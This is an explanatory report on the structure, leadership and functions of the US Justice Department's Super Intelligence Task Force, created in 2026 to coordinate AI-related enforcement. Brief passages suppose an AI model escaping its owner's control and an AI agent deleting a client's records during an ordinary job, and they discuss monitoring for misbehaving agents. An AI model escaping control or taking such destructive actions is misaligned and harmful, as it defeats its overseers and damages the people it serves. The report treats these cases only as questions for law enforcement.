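# Structure and mandate of the US Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force

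## How the Justice Department works and what led to the task force

The Super Intelligence Task Force is a coordinating body inside the United States Department of Justice, the federal government's law office and chief prosecutor. Attorney General Todd Blanche created it in a memorandum of 13 October 2026 (the October memo), and the department announced it on 5 November. According to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026), the task force coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving artificial intelligence (AI). It is also the department's main link to a separate White House group with a similar name, the Super Intelligence Force (the White House Force). The task force absorbs the AI Litigation Task Force, which the department set up in January to challenge state AI laws, according to *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*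 (Stanciuc, 2026). In these names, "super intelligence" means AI of any kind and does not imply a machine cleverer than people. Federal agencies have used the term this way since a presidential order of September 2026.

### Ranks and components

Congress created the office of Attorney General in 1789 and the Justice Department, which the Attorney General heads, in 1870. The president nominates the Attorney General and the Senate confirms the choice. By law, nearly all functions of the department's officers, agencies and staff belong to the Attorney General, who may delegate them to any subordinate. The Attorney General can therefore form a unit for a new kind of case from existing staff without asking Congress, as long as existing funds cover the cost.

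The Deputy Attorney General ranks second, runs the department from day to day and oversees its criminal and national security work. The Associate Attorney General ranks third and oversees mainly civil work, which covers non-criminal lawsuits over money, conduct or legal rights. An Associate Deputy Attorney General, despite the similar title, is a senior aide who handles particular subjects for the Deputy and needs no Senate vote. According to Stanciuc, the Associate Attorney General and an Associate Deputy Attorney General lead the task force together.

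The department's litigating divisions, most of them led by an assistant attorney general, handle its courtroom work. The Criminal Division prosecutes fraud, computer crime and organized crime. The National Security Division handles espionage, terrorism, export control violations and hacking by foreign states. The Civil Division defends the federal government against lawsuits and also files suits, for instance to recover public money that a contractor obtained by fraud. Other divisions handle competition, civil rights and environmental law. The department calls any such division, office or bureau a "component".

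The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is also a component. Its agents gather evidence and make arrests, but prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. Most federal prosecutors work for the US attorneys, the department's chief regional lawyers. There are 93 US attorneys for 94 judicial districts, since one covers both Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands. The president appoints them with the Senate's consent, and by custom they have a good deal of local independence, although the Attorney General can direct them.

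Because responsibility is spread this way, an Attorney General might want a coordinating body to settle who acts, under which law and in what order. If a gang abroad used AI to clone company executives' voices and talked bank staff in Ohio and Texas into wiring money, FBI offices in both states might open files, and two US attorneys might want the case. The Criminal Division's computer crime specialists might prefer a different statute from the one either US attorney had in mind. The National Security Division would have an interest if a foreign government backed the gang, and the Civil Division might want to recover any money that belonged to a federal programme.

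### The force of an Attorney General's memorandum

An Attorney General's memorandum is a written instruction to staff. A typical example is the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the 9 January memo in which then Attorney General Pam Bondi created the unit on state laws. Bondi addressed it to "all Department of Justice employees" and began with the president's stated policy, which her instructions were meant to carry out.

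Attorneys General have often set up task forces by such orders. In 2018 Jeff Sessions, an Attorney General in Trump's first term, ordered a Cyber-Digital Task Force. According to the Justice Department's *Attorney General Sessions Announces New Cybersecurity Task Force*, he wanted it to review the department's existing work against cyber threats and identify how federal law enforcement could improve it. Its mandate was largely to study and report, whereas Blanche's task force is also meant to steer cases.

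An Attorney General can use a memo of this kind to tell prosecutors which cases to put first, require them to seek approval before bringing certain charges, move staff, or decide which office speaks for the department on a subject. Department employees who ignore the instructions risk discipline.

A Justice Department memo has much less force outside the department. Only Congress can create a federal crime, and the courts decide what a criminal statute means. In *Abramski v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court said it had never held that the government's reading of a criminal statute deserves any deference. A prosecutor who stretches a fraud statute to cover a new use of AI gets no help in court from a memo that supports that reading.

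Defendants can seldom defend themselves by showing that the department broke its internal rules. In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), tax investigators had made recordings without the approvals that their own agency's manual required, but the Supreme Court still let prosecutors use the recordings as evidence.

An Attorney General can issue regulations that bind the public where a statute grants that power, normally after publishing a draft and inviting comments. A memorandum does not have to go through this procedure, because the Administrative Procedure Act exempts an agency's internal organization and general statements of policy. However, a memorandum cannot by itself impose a duty on a company, a state or an independent federal agency, and a later Attorney General can withdraw it with a signature.

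It may still change how outsiders behave. Companies that learn what prosecutors look for when deciding whether to charge a firm have good reason to adapt, and the department's guidance of 3 December 2026 on companies' AI controls relies on that incentive.

### From the June order to the change of name

The criminal side of the task force's work has a precedent in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Donald Trump signed in June 2026. Trump opened the order by crediting American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to a refusal to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order also directs the Justice Department to prioritize AI-facilitated cybercrime cases under three existing statutes, which cover identity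 fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. This instruction is a continuing one with no deadline, whereas other agencies had until 1 August to devise a voluntary framework under which AI companies would disclose their models.

The combination suggests an approach the administration has largely kept to since. It has put few new legal duties on the companies that build AI and has relied on existing criminal law against people who misuse it.

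In September Trump pitched "super intelligence" as a new name for artificial intelligence in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social media platform, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". More than 50,000 of them voted, and 65% preferred "super". On 29 September, about a week after the speech, he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026).

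According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a client alert from the Washington law firm Wiley, executive departments and agencies must, as far as the law permits, write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The requirement covers official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents. It applies only going forward, so existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording until Congress or an agency changes them.

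Trump defined "super intelligence" using the definition that Congress had already given to artificial intelligence in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. Under that Act, AI is a machine-based system that serves objectives set by people by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. The definition sets no minimum level of ability, so spam filters, programs that score loan applications and chatbots can all count as "super intelligence" in federal usage.

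The word ordinarily means something very different. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the term, used it for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. As *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains, AI developers differ over the details, but the term typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Some companies that deal with the Justice Department still use it in that sense. Giella cites a recent warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that superintelligence is coming soon and that leaders must not allow a "handover" of society to AI. A company's safety plan for superintelligence and a federal memo on super intelligence may therefore concern quite different systems.

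The legal definition may still change. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, until 28 November, a period of 60 days, to draft a definition of SI for Congress and advise whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. On 6 December, Giella reported that the term was still causing confusion and that some federal agencies continued to write "AI".

The renaming has had little legal effect on the Justice Department so far and has not changed prosecutors' powers. Wiley notes that it changed federal terminology but not the range of technologies that federal law covers. The firm expects practical problems if federal terms diverge from those in state laws, industry standards and companies' compliance programs, the internal systems that companies use to prevent and detect breaches of law. State laws and technical standards generally use the term "AI", so a lawyer comparing them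 with a new federal document must first establish that both refer to the same thing.

### The Accord

Trump signed a second document on 29 September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Early coverage sometimes conflated it with the naming order. Stanciuc, for example, listed the signatures of six technology executives as part of the order. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, treated the Accord as a separate text, which must be right, since an executive order needs only the president's signature.

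The six who signed with Trump were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Nvidia mainly sells the chips that AI runs on. The other five companies develop frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, which are the subject of the Accord.

The companies promised to police themselves through internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Other reports describe four layers of oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) mentions both internal and external audits, so a company probably sets controls on its models, checks them itself, has independent auditors check them, and then answers to its board of directors for the result.

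The Accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. The phrase "morally binding" accompanied the signing and appeared in headlines such as the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A company that abandoned its audits the morning after signing would have broken a public promise to the president but no statute, so prosecutors would have had nothing to charge.

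Some administration officials nevertheless expect the promises to have severe implications under securities law. They include Scott Kupor, who directs the federal government's personnel office and has a leading part in the White House Force. These officials believe that the implications of outside audits and direct reports to company boards rival traditional government oversight, according to Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*. A company that misleads investors about something important to them may be liable for the falsehood, even if no law required it to do what it claimed. A voluntary promise therefore helps create legal exposure if a firm advertises a control it does not have, or if its directors do nothing about an auditor's warning while the firm reassures the market.

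It is unclear how far that argument extends. It protects investors, so it may not cover a failure that hurts the public without misleading any shareholder. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to turn the Accord into binding regulation, so the Accord could also gain direct legal force later. The Justice Department already cites it in the December guidance.

### The White House Force

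Trump announced the White House Force on social media on Sunday 4 October, the week after he met the leaders of the largest AI companies. According to his post, quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), its task is "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep America ahead in AI. He added that it would protect the interests and improve the lives of all Americans.

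Jay Clayton has the leading role in every account. He is the director of national intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies, and Trump had just made him his chief adviser on AI. Reports differ on who shares the leadership with him. On the day of the announcement, Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, wrote that Clayton would head the group together with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law. Two days later, Curi interviewed Kupor and called him a co-chair, without mentioning the commission's chairman. By November, Stanciuc was naming only Clayton. The evidence suggests that Clayton is the chair and that the commission's chairman had a senior role at the launch. It is unclear whether the commission's chairman and Kupor are Clayton's equals or his deputies.

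The members include the vice president, the defense secretary, the Treasury secretary and David Sacks, the former White House AI chief. Ruberry does not claim to list every member and does not name the Attorney General.

They disagree about regulation. Curi reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has worked privately with Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, to encourage some oversight, including a voluntary process in which the Commerce Department reviews top models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have put models through it. Sacks and Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, worry that new rules would slow development or weaken competition among the leading companies.

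The group has 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government's responsibility should be. Kupor told Curi that one outcome might be to divide AI regulation among several federal agencies, though he thought it was too early to know. He was wary of fixed legislation because he thought it would be based on a static state of knowledge and have unintended consequences. His first task was to consult the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries.

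The White House Force held its first official meeting on Thursday 15 October and adopted a charter, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. The members also agreed to commission a study from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. It will evaluate risk in three areas:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
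- biosecurity and dual-use applications, meaning uses of AI that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends
- the control of AI models and accountability for them

Gold counts the 120 days from the charter's adoption, which would make the deadline 12 February 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement would make it 1 February.

All three subjects relate to the Justice Department's work. Its prosecutors already handle computer intrusions, and before Congress passes a law on the matter, they may well face the question of who is responsible for a model that escapes its owner's control.

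### The October memo and its publication

Blanche signed the October memo nine days after Trump had announced the White House Force and two days before that group first met. The memo remained internal for just over three weeks, until the department announced the task force on 5 November. *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (Bonk, 2026) quotes the department's stated aim of ensuring that the technology is not "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad". Blanche promised in a statement that the department would go on "identifying and prosecuting individuals whose use of SI violates the law". He used "SI" to mean AI, including the tools that fraudsters already use, rather than in its older sense of machines that do not yet exist.

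The task force is only partly an offshoot of the White House Force. Blanche made it the department's link to that group within days of the group's creation, but two of its main lines of work are older. Bondi had set up the unit on state laws in January, and Trump had told prosecutors in June to give priority to AI-enabled cybercrime. In October Blanche put both under one leadership and used the government's new name for AI in the task force's title.

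| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January 2026 | Bondi creates the AI Litigation Task Force |
| June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 and asks prosecutors to prioritize AI-facilitated cybercrime |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14434 on the name "super intelligence"; he and six executives sign the Accord |
| 4 October 2026 | Trump announces the White House Force |
| 13 October 2026 | Blanche signs the October memo, which creates the task force |
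| 15 October 2026 | The White House Force meets and adopts its charter |
| 5 November 2026 | The Justice Department announces the task force |
| 3 December 2026 | The department issues its guidance on companies' AI controls |

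## Who leads the task force and who belongs to it

The Justice Department announced the task force on 5 November and named two leaders, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward and Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss. J News Network's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), which is based on the department's news release, mentions no other leader. However, the October memo reportedly makes Attorney General Blanche a co-chair with them.

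Both versions can be true, since an Attorney General can chair a group and leave subordinates to run it. Bondi allowed for this in the January Justice Department memo on the unit for state laws, which reserved the chair for her or someone she designated and made the Associate Attorney General vice chair. Blanche probably intends something similar, with Woodward and Weiss running the task force and the Attorney General making the decisions that neither can make alone. In its release on the December guidance, the Department of Justice (2026) wrote that Weiss "co-chairs" the task force, which is consistent with two chairs or three.

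### Woodward's and Weiss's posts

Neither man is the Deputy Attorney General. Woodward supervises the Civil, Antitrust, Civil Rights, and Environment and Natural Resources divisions, and the offices that give grants to local police forces and services for crime victims. He was previously a defence lawyer and represented Trump's aide Walt Nauta in the classified documents case, in which Blanche represented Trump.

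Weiss works in the Deputy Attorney General's office, whose criminal and national security responsibilities extend to the FBI and the US attorneys. The pairing joins the civil and criminal sides of the department, at least on paper. The two offices' work overlaps somewhat, because the Antitrust Division, under Woodward, also prosecutes price-fixing as a crime, and US attorneys handle both civil and criminal cases.

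Woodward has more power than Weiss. He can instruct the heads of the divisions below him. Weiss has no division of his own, and the assistant attorneys general who run the Criminal and National Security divisions outrank him. His influence depends on the Deputy's support.

This could matter when the two sides want different things. Suppose a contractor sold a federal agency an AI system that it knew did not work. The Civil Division might want to sue quickly to recover the money, while criminal prosecutors might want it to wait, because a civil suit could give the contractor an early look at their evidence. Woodward could tell the Civil Division to wait. If Weiss wanted the criminal prosecutors to give way instead, he would need the Deputy or Blanche to tell them to. A chair for the Attorney General would make such disputes easier to settle within the task force.

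Blanche also knows the criminal side from his previous post. The Senate confirmed him as Deputy Attorney General in March 2025, and he became acting Attorney General on 2 April 2026, according to Justice Connection's *Fact Sheet on Todd Blanche's Devastating Leadership at the Justice Department*. Justice Connection, an organization of former department employees, is harshly critical of him.

The leaders' public statements give some idea of their interests. Weiss has spoken mostly about companies. J News Network reported that at the launch he wanted the department to "harden regular reporting on SI risk and response" and ensure that firms keep vigorous internal controls. Woodward spoke more generally of promoting innovation and preventing misuse. In December he added that the department wanted companies of all sizes to adopt the technology, and that they should be able to predict how prosecutors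 would assess them.

The December release lists the offices of the Attorney General and the Associate Attorney General as its source, but not the Deputy's office, where Weiss works. This weakly suggests that Woodward's staff may handle much of the task force's routine business.

### The divisions and their work on AI

The October memo reportedly provides for five member divisions, but neither J News Network's account of the launch nor the December release names them. The announced targets are foreign states and the groups they sponsor, cross-border criminal organizations, and people or companies that commit fraud or otherwise break the law. These targets give a fair indication of whose help the task force needs.

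The National Security Division is the natural choice for cases involving foreign states. Much of its AI work involves stopping the theft or illegal export of American technology. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with technology companies in China. The division's lawyers prosecuted him with the local US attorney's office.

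The division also has experience coordinating such cases. In 2023 the Justice and Commerce departments launched the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to enforce export controls. Commerce said adversaries could use the technologies it covers to improve weapons design, speed up military decisions or break encryption. According to the law firm WSGR, the announcement singled out AI as a threat in the hands of China, Iran, Russia and North Korea. The strike force included the FBI, Homeland Security Investigations and 14 US attorneys' offices. Its job included investigating and prosecuting violations as well as coordinating the work.

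The division lost some of that capacity in 2025, when the department disbanded the division's Corporate Enforcement Unit, which had pursued companies for evading sanctions and breaking export controls, according to JD Supra's *Bondi DOJ Pivots on Approach to National Security Enforcement*. Other prosecutors in the division can still bring such cases, but a task force that wanted to pursue a company for selling restricted AI chips abroad would no longer have a dedicated unit to work with.

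The Criminal Division would bring specialists in computer crime, money laundering, organized crime and the sexual exploitation of children. In May 2024 its child exploitation section and federal prosecutors in Wisconsin charged a man with using Stable Diffusion, a widely available image generator, to make obscene pictures of children. The case was an early test of whether existing obscenity law covers AI-generated images. The division also has experience with the corporate issues that interest Weiss. In September 2024 it added questions about AI to its prosecutors' guide for assessing companies' compliance programs.

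The Civil Division was a member of the January unit, so it probably belongs to the task force that absorbed that unit. The division's lawyers defended the Copyright Office against Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who wanted to register a picture with his AI system as its author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court agreed with the government that copyright law requires a human author. The division could also sue contractors who lie to the government about what an AI product can do.

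Other divisions have worked on AI too, although their work fits the announced targets less closely. In August 2024 the Antitrust Division sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. It alleged that competing landlords were sharing private data through the software and letting an algorithm push up rents. That was a civil competition case, which didn't require proof that anyone had deceived tenants.

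The task force could do little without the FBI's agents, although the bureau is not a litigating division. In July 2024 the FBI helped disrupt a Russian operation that used AI-assisted software to create fake American profiles on social media. Investigators seized two domains and searched 968 accounts. The department has since cut back this kind of work too. CyberScoop reported that Bondi disbanded the FBI task force that countered foreign governments' influence on American politics in February 2025, as one of her first acts as Attorney General. She wanted to free resources for priorities she considered more pressing.

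### The fraud division, US attorneys and new members

Membership is least clear for the National Fraud Enforcement Division, which Blanche organized in April 2026 to prosecute people who steal or misuse taxpayers' money. There are good reasons to include it, since fraud is one of the task force's announced targets, and at the launch Blanche mentioned people who use AI to target "American taxpayers".

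The division also took over prosecutors whom the task force might once have drawn from the Criminal Division. It assumed control of the Health Care Fraud Unit, the Tax Section and the Market, Government, and Consumer Fraud Unit, according to the Department of Justice's *Creation of the National Fraud Enforcement Division* (2026). If a clinic used AI to write thousands of false patient records and billed Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, the case would now probably go to the fraud division. The division may also handle cases against start-ups that deceive investors about their AI. If it were not part of the task force, many of the department's fraud specialists would be outside the group that coordinates AI fraud cases.

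US attorneys' offices will bring many of the AI cases, whatever their formal status in the task force. Their role in earlier task forces has varied. The 2018 Cyber-Digital Task Force included representatives of the US attorneys, the Criminal and National Security divisions, and offices for legal policy and privacy, according to the Department of Justice. Joint Task Force October 7, set up in 2025 to pursue those responsible for the Hamas attack on Israel, left prosecutions with the US attorneys in the districts where they arose. The department assigned the Deputy Attorney General's office, where Weiss now works, to coordinate with them. A similar arrangement would suit the AI task force because it respects the US attorneys' customary independence while giving officials in Washington a say.

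Adding members should be easy. In January, Bondi reserved the right to add components to her unit later. Blanche can do the same under his general power to delegate, even without such a clause. If the fraud division or the Antitrust Division is not a member, a short memo could add it.

### A coordinating body and a division

Blanche created both a division and a coordinating body in 2026, and the two work very differently. A division has a chief who commands its prosecutors, and it normally has its own line in the department's budget request to Congress. People who represent their divisions on a coordinating body usually keep their existing jobs, salaries and supervisors. They can agree that a case deserves priority, but a prosecutor in a division or a US attorney's office still has to bring it.

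In April Blanche gave the fraud division the means to bring cases itself. Its head could immediately set priorities and allocate resources in the three groups the division took over. Each US attorney's office had 21 days to assign the division an experienced prosecutor, who would stay in the home district but work on the division's cases. The division was to receive, within 14 days, a list of all current investigations that had reached the department's prosecutors and involved fraud against taxpayer-funded programmes.

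Blanche then gave the Office of Legal Policy, which advises the department's leaders, 30 days to recommend which other criminal prosecutors should move to the division. The Deputy Attorney General had three business days to decide, and the transfers were to follow within 90 days. The division was also to draw up a hiring plan and help create a National Fraud Detection Center to find leads. Blanche told the FBI to make more agents, analysts and forensic accountants available for the division's cases.

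Even so, the Criminal Division's appeals lawyers and money laundering specialists continued to support the new division, and the Civil Division had to appoint a liaison so that prosecutors could combine criminal charges with civil claims. The AI task force is meant to make such links across a much wider range of cases.

Law360's *DOJ Envisions 'Full-Fledged Law Firm' To Combat Gov't Fraud* reported that the fraud division was rapidly reshaping the department less than six months after its creation. White-collar crime specialists told Law360 that the division had also prompted more companies to investigate themselves. The AI task force may influence companies too, but for now it must do so mainly through guidance and other offices' cases.

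Some task forces have dedicated staff. The FBI had to keep Joint Task Force October 7 staffed with enough agents, analysts and linguists experienced in terrorism cases. The Department of Justice also included the National Security Division lawyers who had led those investigations from the start. Blanche could give the AI task force a similar core of investigators and prosecutors without turning it into a division. Neither J News Network's account of the launch nor the December release mentions such a core.

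A coordinating body is easy to set up and to close. Bondi's department disbanded the FBI's foreign influence group and Task Force KleptoCapture, which had brought several agencies together to enforce sanctions against Russia. When such a group closes, its members can return to their usual work. Closing the fraud division would be harder because the department would have to reassign whole units and the people it had hired for them.

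### Staff and cost

The department did not disclose the task force's staff size or cost at the launch, as Stanciuc noted. The December release contains no figures for either.

The direct cost may well be low if the members are all on loan from their divisions. The main burden would then be the time they take from other cases, and the department has fewer people to spare than it did. Justice Connection counts more than 16,000 departures under Blanche's leadership, including a quarter of the department's attorneys. The organization is campaigning against him, and its figure does not show how many replacements the department has hired. Still, losses on that scale would make it harder for divisions to lend experienced lawyers to the task force.

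Senior officials have also been leaving. One of Blanche's top legal advisers announced their departure on 6 November, the day after the department unveiled the task force. Law360's *Top Blanche Adviser Among Latest To Exit DOJ* described it as the latest in a series of prominent resignations since the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections that Tuesday. Woodward and Weiss were still in their posts on 3 December.

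## The six functions in the October memo

Blanche's October memo reportedly gives the task force six functions. Geekweek Interia's *USA chcą kontrolować superinteligencję. Jednostka do walki z przestępczością* (2026), a Polish article published two days after the launch, lists most of them. Stanciuc, relying on the trade publication Nextgov, adds that the group will set priorities. The law firm Sidley's summary of the memo, *DOJ Establishes Super Intelligence Task Force to Coordinate AI-Related Enforcement*, confirms that the task force will coordinate enforcement and act as the main contact with the White House Force.

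Neither Geekweek Interia nor Stanciuc numbers the functions or quotes the memo's wording for them. Together the accounts describe six continuing tasks, although Blanche may have divided or ordered them differently:

- coordinating the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI
- settling overlaps between offices that have a claim to the same case
- setting priorities and writing policy on how to prosecute AI crimes
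- assessing whether companies have adequate safeguards against misuse
- advising on future regulation of AI
- serving as the department's main link to the White House Force

The task force also takes over the staff, records and current work of the January unit on state laws. That is a one-time transfer, so it is probably not one of the six functions. If Blanche did count it, he must have combined two of the others.

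The task force has no known deadline for any of these tasks and no known duty to report on them. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes a time limit that applies only to the White House Force.

### Coordinating criminal and civil cases

Accounts differ on the scope of the first function. According to Geekweek Interia, the task force will conduct and supervise criminal cases as well as enforce civil law, while Sidley and Dille mention only coordination. Their version is more likely, because the task force would need its own trial lawyers to conduct cases, and the department announced none. If Blanche added some later, a federal statute would let him send them to handle a case in any district.

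As coordinators, Woodward, Weiss and the divisions' representatives would discuss which office leads a case, whether a civil suit should wait for a prosecution, and who may see which evidence. They would usually reach an internal agreement, and outsiders might notice only that an indictment and a civil suit came on the same morning. This coordination rests on the Attorney General's statutory authority to supervise all litigation in which the United States is a party.

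The Justice Manual, the department's handbook of internal policy, already encourages prosecutors and civil lawyers to consult each other early, in a chapter on coordinating parallel criminal, civil, regulatory and administrative proceedings. But this guidance applies case by case, so two offices could follow it and still not know that they were investigating customers of the same voice-cloning service. A body that sees AI cases from several divisions is more likely to notice the connection.

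Courts limit how closely the department's civil and criminal lawyers can cooperate, and Woodward and Weiss can't waive those limits. A grand jury is a panel of citizens that examines evidence in secret and decides whether to charge someone with a serious federal crime. In *United States v. Sells Engineering* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the department's civil lawyers must show a judge a particular need before they can see grand jury material for use in a civil suit. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Court let prosecutors use answers that a company officer had given in a civil case, but it suggested that it might object if the government had sued solely to gather evidence for a prosecution.

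The memo also lets the task force make requests, according to Sidley. These could matter a good deal because the task force commands no division. If divisions had to answer, it could at least find out which AI cases were open; otherwise it would depend on goodwill and Blanche's support.

### Settling overlaps between offices

Prosecutors' offices can have overlapping claims to a case, partly because of the rules on where a trial may take place. The Constitution requires a criminal trial to be held where the crime occurred, but a federal statute lets prosecutors charge a crime that crossed district lines in any district where it began, continued or ended. If a fraud has victims in 40 districts, the office in any of those districts might therefore be able to bring the case.

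US attorneys usually settle such questions among themselves, and the Deputy Attorney General can decide if they can't agree. The task force could hear AI disputes before they reach the Deputy. Its leaders could recommend that one office take the lead, and most US attorneys would probably agree, especially if they kept part of the case. A US attorney who objected could still insist on a decision from the Deputy or the Attorney General.

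Settlements create a similar problem. Under the Justice Manual, one US attorney's office cannot promise that another will drop a matter without that office's consent. A company whose AI product had harmed people across the country would want a single agreement that ended its legal exposure everywhere. The task force would be well placed to collect the necessary consents.

The scope of this function is unclear. Geekweek Interia refers to overlaps between "departments" as well as prosecutors' offices, and the Polish word could mean divisions of the Justice Department or other federal departments. The difference matters in an export case because Blanche can order his own divisions to stand aside but would have to negotiate with the Commerce Department, which issues licences for sensitive technology and can impose its own penalties.

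### Setting priorities and writing prosecution policy

Prosecutors have more possible cases than time, so they use priorities to decide which to take first. Trump had already made AI-facilitated cybercrime a high priority in June. The task force could be more specific, for instance by putting the prosecution of attacks on hospitals ahead of small online frauds, or by setting a minimum loss below which federal prosecutors would normally leave a case to the states. Defendants would struggle to challenge such choices. In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), the Supreme Court observed that judges are poorly placed to review the government's enforcement priorities.

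Stanciuc also reported that the group will write rules on how to prosecute AI crimes. The department had begun writing such rules before Trump returned to office. In February 2024 Lisa Monaco, then Deputy Attorney General, announced that prosecutors would seek stiffer sentences where misuse of AI made an offence significantly more dangerous. She created no new crime and left sentencing to judges. A rule from the task force could work the same way, or it could require prosecutors to consult a specialist before they charge a developer for what a customer did with its model.

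Most such rules would need to be signed by someone more senior than Woodward or Weiss, since only the Attorney General or the Deputy could bind every federal prosecutor. The group's first known product is consistent with this limit. The Department of Justice credited the task force in the title of its December release on companies' AI controls, but in the text it described the guidance as its own, issued "in coordination with" the group.

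The Justice Manual also limits how the department may issue and use guidance documents. A prosecutor could ask a company why it had ignored a recommendation to test its AI systems every month, but could not charge it for the missed test alone.

### Assessing companies' safeguards

The task force will assess whether companies use adequate safeguards against abuse, according to Geekweek Interia. Prosecutors already examine a company's controls when they decide whether to charge it and what settlement to accept, and the task force could help them do so in cases involving AI. It could also review companies not suspected of wrongdoing, which would be closer to regulation.

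The first reading is more plausible because the department has no general power to inspect a company's AI systems. Prosecutors investigating a possible crime can use a grand jury subpoena, an order to hand over documents or testify. Civil lawyers investigating fraud against the government can issue a similar demand. Both tools require an investigation, so a company that isn't under one could decline to show the task force anything, although a firm that wanted federal contracts might prefer to cooperate.

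At the launch, Weiss said the purpose of companies' controls was that "SI technology behaves as intended", J News Network reported. His statement points to an ambitious version of the task, one that covers malfunctions as well as misuse such as a customer planning a fraud with a chatbot. An AI agent might malfunction by deleting a client's records during an ordinary job, possibly without anyone intending harm. Many federal crimes require intent or knowledge, so prosecutors would often find malfunctions much harder to charge than misuse. They would probably need to show that people at the company knew of the danger and lied about it, or deliberately avoided finding out.

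The published accounts don't explain who would do the technical work. Judging whether a company's monitoring can catch a misbehaving AI agent takes engineers as well as lawyers. The FBI employs computer specialists, and prosecutors can hire outside experts, but few of them will have worked on the most advanced models. If the task force turned to experts from the leading AI companies, it would have to manage their conflicts of interest.

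### Advising on regulation

The department will also advise on future AI rules, and Geekweek Interia reported that it should support American technology and avoid excessive burdens on domestic companies. Congress, the president and the regulatory agencies would still make the decisions. The task force could contribute draft bills, comments on another agency's proposal, or an opinion on whether an existing criminal statute covers a particular kind of harm.

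The department does this work routinely. Its Office of Legal Policy develops proposals, its Office of Legislative Affairs deals with Congress, and the White House budget office collects departments' views before the administration takes a position on a bill. The task force would presumably supply AI expertise and leave the formal steps to those offices. How they will divide the work is unclear.

Prosecutors learn early where the law has gaps, because they have to turn cases away. If several US attorneys had to drop cases because no statute covered an AI system acting without a person's instructions, Congress would benefit from hearing about it.

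The instruction to keep burdens low may influence what the task force passes on, though. Officials who favour light regulation could treat every successful prosecution as evidence that existing law is enough, even though prosecutors act after harm has occurred and the cases they win reveal little about accidents that a safety rule might have prevented. The White House Force's report on the federal government's responsibility for AI will be an early test of this influence, since it covers the same ground and the task force is the obvious source of the department's contribution.

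### The link to the White House Force

The task force is the department's "principal point of contact" with the White House Force, in Sidley's words. At the launch, Blanche said its purpose was to "facilitate our partnership" with Clayton, who chairs the White House Force, according to J News Network. The liaison role carries no power to decide anything by itself. It involves passing on questions and information, so its influence depends on what the two sides choose to share.

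Much of the communication between the department and the White House Force should be uncontroversial. The Force may want to know how often criminals use AI against power companies, or whether prosecutors need a new statute. The department may want the Force's help in getting another agency to share technical evidence. Without a single point of contact, several divisions might send the White House different answers to the same question.

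The White House Force has told AI laboratories to report incidents and, according to Stan, warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A report of a serious incident could interest prosecutors, and it could easily reach them through the liaison. Companies that expected this might have their lawyers remove useful details from every report.

Aviation regulators dealt with a similar problem in 1976, when NASA began collecting pilots' confidential reports of their own mistakes. NASA removes the names, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally does not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. No comparable promise is known for reports to the White House Force.

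#### The rules on White House contact

Contact about particular cases is the most sensitive part of the liaison's work. The Justice Manual chapter *Congressional and White House Relations* (2015, revised April 2022) limits such contact. The limits go back to the aftermath of Watergate, the scandal in which President Richard Nixon tried to obstruct a criminal investigation that threatened his staff. Attorney General Griffin Bell announced an early version in 1978, and Merrick Garland, President Joe Biden's Attorney General, restated the policy in a July 2021 memo.

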